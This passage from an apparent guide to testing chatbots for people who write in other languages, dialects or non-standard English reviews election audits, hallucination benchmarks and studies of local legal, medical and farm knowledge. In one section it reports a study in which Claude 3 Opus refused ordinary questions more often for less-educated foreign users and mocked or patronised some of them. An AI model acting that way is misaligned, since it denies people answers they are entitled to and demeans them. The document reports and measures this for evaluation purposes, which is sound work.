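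About 64% of the loss in Spanish came from missing detail. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, a form of identification or the option of casting a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming that the voter is eligible. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete and accurate answer only 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English. Wu and colleagues calculated an accuracy score that depends only on getting a yes or no right, and also rated how comprehensive each answer was. An accuracy score like theirs would have missed most of these faults on its own.

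The models often had the information that their answers left out. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 it can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four mentioned the signature check. A test with only direct questions would therefore overestimate how much voters learn from asking general questions.

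Some errors were more serious. All the models except Gemini gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline of five business days to correct a mismatched signature, when the rule for 2026 is five calendar days. A voter who trusted the old deadline could lose their vote.

#### Differences between models

| Model | English | Spanish | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 |
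| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

The figures are shares of answers that were accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet are calculated from the drops that de la Fuente and colleagues report. All six models did worse in Spanish, but the choice of model mattered more than the language. A voter who asked GPT-5.5 in Spanish was more likely to get an accurate and complete answer than one who asked Grok, Sonnet, DeepSeek or Muse Spark in English. Gemini nearly matched GPT-5.5 in English but fell far behind it in Spanish, so a team that compared only their English results would miss the main difference between them.

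Comparing models can also help tell a faulty system from missing information. In Arizona, every model scored 70% or less, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that up-to-date rules were hard for any model to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available but some models failed to use it.

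The gap almost disappeared for the leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, probably because journalists have debunked the best-known claims so often. The Spanish answers were still harder to check. One in six had no linked source, compared with about 3% of the English answers, and 69% pointed to an official source, compared with 81% in English.

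Among the ordinary questions, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. When the models did cite sources, the mix was about the same in both languages. The Spanish answers may therefore have fallen short more because the models didn't search the web than because good Spanish pages are scarce. But the researchers did not compare the models with search on and off, and the models may have skipped searching on questions they would have answered badly anyway.

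#### How far the result can be trusted

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, although chatbots can answer differently each time. This has little effect on the overall gap, which is based on 900 ordinary answers in each language, but matters more for a single model with 150 answers per language. GPT-5.5's seven-point drop is small enough to be due to chance (see "Grading the answers and judging whether a gap is real").

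The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the accuracy figures are probably lower than a national test would give. The test covered the same states in both languages, so the gap between them is more reliable than either accuracy figure. Even in Pennsylvania, which had the best English results, accuracy fell from 82% in English to 57% in the other language.

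Analysts tested five of the models through an interface for software developers, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. Meta offered no similar access to Muse Spark, so analysts typed its questions by hand, and its results are not strictly comparable with the others. All the answers date from June 2026, before developers had finished preparing their chatbots for the November election.

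The published questions also contain a small translation fault. The English question about voting by mail in Michigan includes a follow-up about whether the voter must request a ballot before every election, but the Spanish version omits it. A Spanish answer that didn't mention repeat requests might look less complete than the English one only because of this omission. One such mismatch can't produce a 16-point gap across 150 question pairs, but it shows why a second reader should compare both versions line by line before the test.

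#### The 2024 result

An earlier audit found more errors in both languages. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, worked with the Spanish-language fact-checkers at Factchequeado. They asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, in both English and Spanish. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports inaccuracies in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones.

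With 125 answers in each language, the difference is about 11 answers, which could be due to chance. The examples are more informative than the percentages. Arizona has "federal only" voters, who have not proved their citizenship and so can vote only in federal elections. When asked about the term in Spanish, Meta's Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus told the user to contact the authorities in their own country, with Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Both models treated the language of the question as a sign of where the person lived.

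The share of wrong answers was much lower in 2026, but the two audits can't measure progress precisely because they used different questions, and the 2024 fact-checkers marked an answer as inaccurate for any false statement or broken link. The main weakness in Spanish seems to have changed from answers about the wrong country to answers that lack a necessary detail. A voter could notice the wrong country much more easily than a missing detail.

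### Invented details in four languages

Election questions test what a model knows or can find. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) removes most of that difficulty by giving the model a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, measures hallucination, which here means fluent text that the passage does not support. An error therefore means that the model failed to read or use the passage.

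Thoresen and Smart had too many answers to grade by hand, so they trained software to grade them. They had a language model rewrite correct answers with false names, dates or numbers and mark the altered parts. They then used these examples to train a much smaller model to recognise unsupported tokens. They produced examples in 215 languages and trained graders for 30, but have published results for only four. The table gives the share of answers with at least one token that the grader flagged as unsupported.

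| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable values. The smallest model was by far the worst, but even the two largest had apparent hallucinations in nearly a fifth of their Icelandic answers.

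Some of that difference may come from the grader. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may wrongly flag correct text, especially in languages where its training examples were poorer. They also point out that tokenizers split Icelandic into more tokens than English, which gives the grader more chances to flag something. If it wrongly flagged 1% of tokens, each independently, it would flag about 10% of fully correct 10-token answers and 18% of 20-token ones. The same correct answer could therefore look almost twice as risky in a language that needs twice as many tokens.

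The share of all tokens flagged is less sensitive to length and shows the same ranking. For Cogito 70B, it is 2% in English and 15% in Icelandic. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size will remain uncertain until Icelandic speakers check a sample of the grader's decisions. The models are also small ones that anyone can download, so the rates shouldn't be applied to the strongest commercial chatbots.

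### What developers publish about their newest models

Anthropic's table of Claude scores relative to English shows most clearly how the newest models perform across languages. The scores come from Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of a large general-knowledge exam.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
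| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 has nearly closed the gap on this exam in all 14 languages that Anthropic lists besides English. It scores at least 99.4% in each of the other eight: Portuguese, Italian, French, Indonesian, German, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. Cheaper models have also improved quickly. On an earlier version of the page, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 at 78.3% in Swahili, although on a different translation of the exam.

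The cheapest model still has the widest gaps, and a service for people with little money may well depend on a cheap model. The test also used the models' highest effort setting, which a free service might not pay for. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, which made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a score. Most of Fable's remaining gaps are no larger than that, so small differences between its languages mean little.

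A new release can also be slightly worse. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the main version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little below the older o3-high in all 13 languages OpenAI tested. A team should repeat its own language tests whenever the model behind its service changes.

Near-equal exam scores in two languages do not guarantee equally useful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Spanish exam score was 98.2% of its English score, and Sonnet 5.5's is 99.0%. Yet Sonnet 4.6, released between the two, scored 14 points lower in Spanish than in English in the election audit in June 2026. The exam requires a model to choose the right option from a list, while answering a voter requires it to decide which details to include.

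Anthropic advises developers to submit text in a language's own script for the best results, but many people type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters. The published scores for these languages don't show how well the model will serve those people, so the team needs to include messages typed in Latin letters in its test.

Developers publish nothing about the great majority of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, so most languages have no score to interpret. Anthropic reports results for 15 of the exam's 42 languages, including English. Google DeepMind says its open model Gemma 4 supports more than 140 languages, but support means only that the model can process a language, not that it answers well in it.

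Anthropic's table doesn't include Hausa, Amharic or Northern Sotho, which together have tens of millions of speakers. In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English on one test, but 58.5% in Hausa, 42.7% in Amharic and 37.4% in Northern Sotho. Current models are probably much better, given the progress in Swahili and Yoruba, but a team can't infer accuracy in Hausa from a score in Yoruba. It has to test Hausa directly and then compare the result with the help people already have, as researchers did for clinical questions in Rwanda (see "Comparing the system with the help people already have").

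## Testing knowledge of local conditions

An AI system can answer in flawless English but give information that is correct only for another country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite accountants in Canada who had to correct AI-generated advice during the 2026 tax season because it applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. Translated test questions can't reveal this error, so a team has to test knowledge of each region separately from language.

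Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, kept the language constant and changed only the place. They took 100 legal problems posted on Reddit, removed clues to where each poster lived, and asked three models from late 2024 about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers looked up each law the models cited. They found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were trivial, such as a reference to a neighbouring subsection, but the rate of serious errors rose more steeply, from 24% for Los Angeles to 37% for London and 46% for Sydney.

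### Why answers fail in particular places

Models are less accurate about places that people write less about, and can be even less accurate below the national level. In the Sydney answers, 39% of those citing Australia's federal employment law contained an error, compared with all 32 of those citing the state's tenancy law. Curran and colleagues suspect that the web contains far less about state law, although they could not inspect the models' training text. A team that tests only national rules would miss this weakness.

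Medical advice also depends on place. A fever that suggests flu in Toronto may call for a malaria test in western Kenya. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) notes that cancer patients in Africa typically seek care much later than patients in Western countries, which changes what a doctor should do at the first visit. The available medicines and diagnostic equipment differ too.

Farmers face the same problem with seeds and chemicals. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI farm advisers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a survey of more than 800 users, half of those who had not followed the advice said they couldn't get or afford what it required. The advice may be agronomically correct, but these farmers can't use it.

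It is harder for users to notice when an answer assumes another country's rules. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English answers used US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers used China's. Without that instruction, the English answers were more often general or compared several countries. A developer who tells a chatbot to commit to one answer may therefore cause it to give wrong answers where it would otherwise have been vague.

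*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports the same pattern in advice about emergencies. Adding one sentence that placed the user in the United States raised the share of answers recommending an emergency room from 20% to 97% in Chinese and from 13% to 70% in Spanish. In English the share rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance with 30 answers per condition. The increase was probably smaller in English because the model already answered English speakers as if they were in the United States.

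### Recall of facts by country

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of language and country together. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions, mostly about official health and population statistics. The study tested eight models in five languages on matching questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

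| Questions about | Asked in English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The eight models answered questions about Britain asked in Yoruba more accurately than questions about Nigeria asked in English. Letting them reply in English to questions in a Nigerian language changed accuracy on Nigeria by less than two points, so they mostly lacked knowledge of Nigeria rather than the ability to express it in the local language. The best three models scored 66–79% on the British and American questions, but none of the eight scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language.

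Afolabi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of the questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics. A team that tested only capitals and presidents would therefore overestimate how well the model knew Africa. Part of the difficulty is with numbers themselves, since an earlier test on US counties found 56.8% accuracy on narrative questions and less than 15.5% on numerical ones. But that can't explain why the models did so much better on British and American statistics.

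The 20% figure is evidence that models retain few detailed local figures, even public ones. It does not estimate how often Nigerian users get wrong answers, because few people ask a chatbot for a fertility rate and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report. Afolabi and colleagues think models retain so few of these figures because they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose. If so, letting a chatbot look up the tables should help more than further training.

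Other tests also find differences between countries, though not always in the same direction. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found no model that was equally good on facts about nine countries. *ListQA* (2026) reports the weakest recall for Africa and Asia, but 78% of its questions concern North America, so its overall score barely reflects this weakness. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that the small model Apertus-8B correctly answered 68% of trivia questions about Africa and 59% of those about Europe, though the African questions may have been easier. A comparison between countries is much more convincing when it uses the same questions for each, as *NaijaFacts* does.

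### African and US medical exam questions

AfriMed-QA contains 15,275 health questions in English from 621 contributors, most of them in African countries. About 3,900 are multiple-choice exam questions from medical experts, whom Olatunji and colleagues told to use only African sources. GPT-4o, the best of the 30 models tested, answered 79.3% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 88.1% of the questions in MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7% on the AfriMed-QA questions and 83.3% on MedQA.

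The number of answer options explains little of GPT-4o's gap of nearly nine points. Most of the African questions had five options and the US ones had four, so guesses were less likely to be right on the African questions. But if GPT-4o knew 84.1% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 88.1% with four options and 87.3% with five, a difference of less than one point.

It is less clear that missing African knowledge explains the rest of the gap. Eight of the 29 models with both scores did better on the African questions. Models also did better on questions that mentioned African places, perhaps because trainees wrote most of them. GPT-4o scored 87% on the Kenyan questions and 70% on the South African ones, but all 54 South African questions were about paediatrics, a difficult subject for models. Clinicians marked which questions required African expertise, and they rated GPT-4o's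 answers to those questions no lower than its answers overall.

Members of the public rated the models' replies to everyday health questions between 3.9 and 4.5 out of 5 for relevance, but only between 1.2 and 1.9 for reflecting the local African context. Some of those questions needed no local detail, so the low scores don't mean that the replies were wrong. But they show that people notice things about an answer that an exam may not measure.

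The difference between the two exams has persisted in newer models, though it looks small. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that pick an option quickly without writing out their reasoning. The best two scored 0.95 on AfriMed-QA and 0.98–0.99 on MedQA. These scores measure how well a model separates right options from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they are not comparable with GPT-4o's percentages.

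### The Kenyan primary-care benchmark

Exam questions leave out much of what a nurse in a rural clinic needs to know. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote 7,606 short patient scenarios, or vignettes, based on their own cases. The researchers removed unsuitable scenarios and those with poor or incomplete clinician responses, then drew a random sample of 507 from the remaining 5,107. The sample covered 12 areas of care, including child health, emergencies and mental health.

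Kenyan clinicians wrote advice for the nurse in each vignette. All 51 were medical graduates, but more than half had less than a year of experience. Five models answered the same vignettes in mid-2025: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience rated the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) in 11 domains. When two raters differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score. Larger differences were discussed.

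| Domain | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Fit to region, culture and resources | 4.33 | 4.86 (o3) |
| Avoidance of demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
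| No critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| No unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |

The models scored much higher than the clinicians on accuracy and safety. Fit to local conditions was one of the clinicians' strongest domains, and o3 led them there by about half a point, compared with two points on accuracy. This is good evidence that models can give advice in English that suits Kenya, and current models are stronger than those in the study.

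But the study's prompt told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, follow local guidelines where appropriate and suit its advice to a community nurse. The study therefore doesn't show what a nurse would get from a chatbot without these instructions. A team could easily test this by sending the same vignettes without them.

The comparison with clinicians also favoured the models. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, which left more room for precautions. Clinicians writing to a nurse could reasonably leave out what she already knew. The raters may also have recognised the models' answers by their length.

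The raters often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 on the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 on the models', where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Such figures tend to be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, but agreement this low still makes the small differences between models unreliable. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof of better care, since a vignette has no patient to examine. A trial in Kenyan clinics provides more direct evidence (see "Comparing the system with the help people already have").

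### Writing local test questions

A team can combine the methods of these studies into a test for its own service.

1. **Collect real questions.** Call-centre records and messages to an existing service are good sources. The farm-adviser teams in Kenya and Bihar drew on 28,896 user questions. Where no service exists, workshops like those with the Kenyan nurses can produce realistic cases.

2. **Ask local experts to write the answers before they see any model's.** Agronomists wrote reference answers to 114 questions for the farm advisers, but Collis and colleagues found it hard to write useful questions with one correct answer. The right fertiliser dose depends on the previous crop, what the farmer has already applied and what the farmer can afford. The expert should add such details to the question or list each acceptable answer with its conditions.

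3. **Record the source, the date and when to check again.** A market price may be out of date tomorrow, while a planting calendar may last a season. In the election audit, most models gave Arizona voters an old deadline, and a test with an undated answer key could have marked it correct.

4. **Mark which answers change by place.** The expert labels each answer as the same everywhere, specific to a country or specific to a district, and someone from another region checks the labels. The team then writes a separate answer for each place it plans to serve. If a model gets 90% of the universal questions right but only 60% of the local ones, missing local knowledge is a more likely cause than poor general knowledge.

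5. **Check that people can follow the advice.** A local pharmacist or farm supplier can say whether a product is in stock and what it costs.

6. **Ask each local question with and without the place name.** An error when the question names the place points to missing knowledge. If the error appears only when the question leaves the place out, the model is assuming the wrong one.

The team should keep the finished questions private, as the farm-adviser programme did with its 114, so that future models don't learn the answers in training.

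### One question in two countries

Suppose a tenant writes, "I moved out 45 days ago and my landlord still has my deposit. How long can they keep it?" In California, the landlord has 21 days after the tenant leaves to return the deposit with a list of any deductions. In England, the landlord must return it within 10 days after the two sides agree on the amount, and a protection scheme covers the deposit during a dispute. The table shows grades for four possible replies.

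| Reply | Tenant in Los Angeles | Tenant in London |
|---|---|---|
| "Your landlord had 21 days to return it." | Correct | Confident error |
| "In California, the limit is 21 days. Other places have different rules." | Correct | Incomplete |
| "The limit depends on local law. Check your lease and write to your landlord." | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Asks where the tenant lives, then gives the rule for that place | Correct | Correct |

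Wang and Suresh would label the third reply generic because it doesn't rely on any one country's rules. Their label describes only the scope of an answer, so the team still has to grade the reply's quality. The reply contains no false statement, so it doesn't count as a confident error, but it fails on completeness because it doesn't give either tenant the limit.

The scoring rule in *WildSEEK* (2026) applies to the first two replies. When the user's country is unknown, the rule marks down an answer that treats US rules as the default, unless the answer clearly says that it applies to the United States or tells the user to check local rules. The first reply would therefore fail even if the tenant lived in Los Angeles, while the second would pass.

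If 90% of the tenants who ask live in Los Angeles and 10% in London, the first reply is 90% accurate overall but gives every London tenant a confident wrong answer. The generic reply is incomplete but doesn't mislead anyone. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would prefer the first reply, even though asking tenants where they live would have served both groups. If a tenant had mentioned London and the chatbot had still said 21 days, asking would not help, and the team would need to give the chatbot a reliable source on English tenancy law.

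## Testing questions from people with less schooling or less English

Two people can ask a chatbot for the same fact in the same language and get answers of different quality. The chatbot may answer differently because it has information about them, either from what they mentioned or from a profile the service keeps. Even without such information, it may respond differently to misspellings, unusual grammar or a long story around the question. A team should test these two causes separately, because keeping the profile from the model could address the first but not the second.

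### What the model knows about the user

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) reports the MIT experiment with invented users. The researchers placed a short user biography before each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B, all in use in 2024, chose from listed answers. As a control, the models answered the same questions with no biography.

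The biographies varied in schooling and English. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another was an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, had also had little schooling. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less-educated users and for the non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude clearly did worse for the less-educated users, the evidence that Llama 3 did worse for Alexei was weaker, and GPT-4's small drops in accuracy could have been due to chance.

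Jimmy's and Alexei's biographies were written in non-standard English, so this comparison can't separate the effect of what the biographies said from the effect of how they were written. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating them, because its biographies used very similar wording and identical hobbies, and differed only in education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

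| Biography | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | Llama 3, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 96.2 | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 79.9 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more educated | 80.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 79.1 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 80.2 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

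Claude lost 26 points on the science questions for the less-educated Iranian, but only four for the less-educated American and less than one for the educated Iranian. Being less educated and Iranian together lowered the score far more than either trait alone. GPT-4's scores barely changed. Llama 3 lost at least 11 points on SciQ with every biography, including the educated American's, and scored higher on TruthfulQA with all of them. Any personal text seems to have affected its answers, so a test of this kind needs both a neutral biography and no biography as controls.

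Part of Claude's loss came from refusals, which count against accuracy in these figures. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. For example, it declined to tell a less-educated Russian user which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused almost no questions, and Llama 3 refused slightly fewer from these users than when there was no biography.

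Poole-Dayan and her co-authors read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less-educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users. If the 43.74% rate was the same for the foreign users alone, they got such a reply to about five of every hundred questions.

Some of the mockery may have come from Claude treating the biography as a role to play, rather than from contempt for the user. In one reply it wrote that "my schoolin'" had covered more practical things, and in another that people "in my village" did not worry about investments. Such replies would be just as useless to the user, but a clearer label on the profile might prevent them.

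Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves this way, and that their generated biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the results. They also acknowledge that they tested only English and a few countries. They think the closest real equivalent is memory features, which carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. The questions stayed the same, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone with little schooling writes the question.

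### Later tests of the same effect

The closest study to a replication on newer models found smaller differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, described the user in one plain sentence, such as "I am" followed by one of 18 identities. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Across the three open models they tested, factual accuracy varied more with education than with religion, race, career, age or gender. The lowest education level tested was high school, so the study leaves out the people most likely to be badly served.

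Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from Llama's internal activity whether an answer was true. It was right 86–87% of the time, whichever identity the prompt contained. Llama apparently still encoded the facts but gave a different answer. The study didn't test any large commercial model, so a team can't assume that the effect has disappeared from current ones, or that it is as large as in Claude 3 Opus.

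Most users never state their education, and models seem to be poor at guessing it. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models struggled to infer who a user was from earlier conversations, and that their answers differed mainly because of the topics of those conversations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise found that most differences in answers between types of user came from explicit descriptions of the user, rather than from names or chat history.

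The choice of cue can even reverse a result. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, kept the task fixed and either stated the user's identity or wrote the instruction in the dialect of the user's group. The two open models refused Black users more often when the prompt stated their identity, and less often when the instruction was in African American English. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gives the same warning in its title. A team should therefore test with the cue its service passes to the model. If the service stores "left school at ten" in a user's profile, the team should include that sentence in its test prompts. If the service stores nothing about the user, how people write matters more.

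### How the question is written

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built FABLE, a set of 190,911 English requests, to find out which features of non-native English affect the answer. They took real Chinese requests that people had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English of varying quality. The instructions set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). At the lowest level, one request began, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

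Thirty-four open models answered a sample of 5,000 requests, and a model judge rated each answer from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much the rating changed with each feature of the request, holding the others constant. Ratings were 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-step improvement in a feature. They had to leave out organisation because it was too closely correlated with the other features. In a second analysis, they compared pairs of requests with similar meanings.

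| Feature of the request | Link with answer quality, 34 models | Link in matched pairs, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Positive, among the strongest | Positive |
| Mechanics | Positive, among the strongest | Positive |
| Vocabulary | Positive, weaker | Positive |
| Language use | Positive, weaker | Negative |
| Organisation | Left out | Close to zero |

The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but requests with poor mechanics still got lower-rated answers. The evidence on grammar is weak because the two analyses gave opposite results. In a separate test of three models, answers tended to match the request's level of content, organisation and vocabulary, so someone who asks for help with a letter because they write poorly may get a weaker letter.

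Steps of 0.14 points are small but can add up. The lowest and highest levels are three steps apart on each of the four features in the main estimate. If every step counts equally and the effects add, answers to the worst-written requests would be rated roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than answers to the best-written ones. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

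FABLE covers writing tasks such as emails, summaries, editing and fiction, so its scores measure the general quality of the writing rather than the share of answers that are factually correct. A team can't convert a 0.14-point fall into a number of wrong medical answers. The model judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect).

The result for content needs particular caution. At the lowest level, the instructions asked for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", but the judge saw an accurate translation of the original request. A model could therefore answer the vague version sensibly and lose marks for missing details it had never received. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning, which is good, but some may still have been bad.

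### Questions in dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured factual accuracy directly. It used software that applies documented grammar rules to turn multiple-choice questions into six varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. The answer options stayed in standard American English.

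Accuracy usually fell, most often by a few percentage points. With Singaporean grammar, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 points on yes-or-no questions from Google users, 1.6 on science questions and 2.8 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Pan and colleagues also report a much larger loss of up to about 20%, but this counts only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English.

| Model | Accuracy, standard English | Accuracy, Singaporean grammar | Originally correct answers that became wrong |
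|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | 11.2% |

After the rewrite, Gemma got wrong more than a fifth of the questions it had first answered correctly, but its accuracy did not change, so it must have gained about as many correct answers on questions it had first got wrong. Its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and guessed answers often change when the wording does. A team should count changes in both directions, because a test that includes only questions the model first answered correctly will miss the gains.

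A few grammar rules caused much of the performance loss, especially using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a clinic in town"), leaving out "is" before a noun ("he a doctor") and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss, and for 64–85% in the American dialects. A developer could therefore make real progress by training on examples of a few constructions.

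All three models were small or are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. Software rules also only roughly imitate how people write. Pan and colleagues cite research that found larger drops with African American English written by people, so their figures may be too low.

### Untidy medical and legal questions

A patient's message can be disorganised, emotional and full of typing errors without the illness being any different. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways, including adding typos and colourful language, and asked four models whether the patient should manage at home. MIT News reports that advice to stay at home became 7 to 9 percent more common for all nine kinds of change. Someone who writes badly might be told to stay at home with an illness that needs a doctor.

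In a companion study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of patient cases to four models, including GPT-4, and to 36 medical students. They conclude that the models' decisions depended more on a patient's style than the students' decisions did. Their main measure, mutual information, captures how well the decision on the original message predicts the decision on the altered one. But it also falls when decisions hardly vary. A model that answers "no" to every message has zero mutual information, even though its decisions never change. The models almost never recommended managing at home, so part of the difference from the students may come from the measure. The share of decisions that changed would be easier to interpret.

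In law, the usual tests leave this problem out. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks measure how well a model does after an expert has selected the relevant facts and put them in order. But about three-quarters of the civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction without one may mention the important date in the middle of a long story, or leave it out.

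Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice law questions, altered in two ways. They either added a typing error every two, three or four words, or put sentences about beautiful scenery around and inside the question. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. With 100 questions this is only a demonstration, and few people make a mistake in every second word. But the change in ranking is a good reason for a team to compare candidate models on messages like those its users will send.

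### Building matched versions of one question

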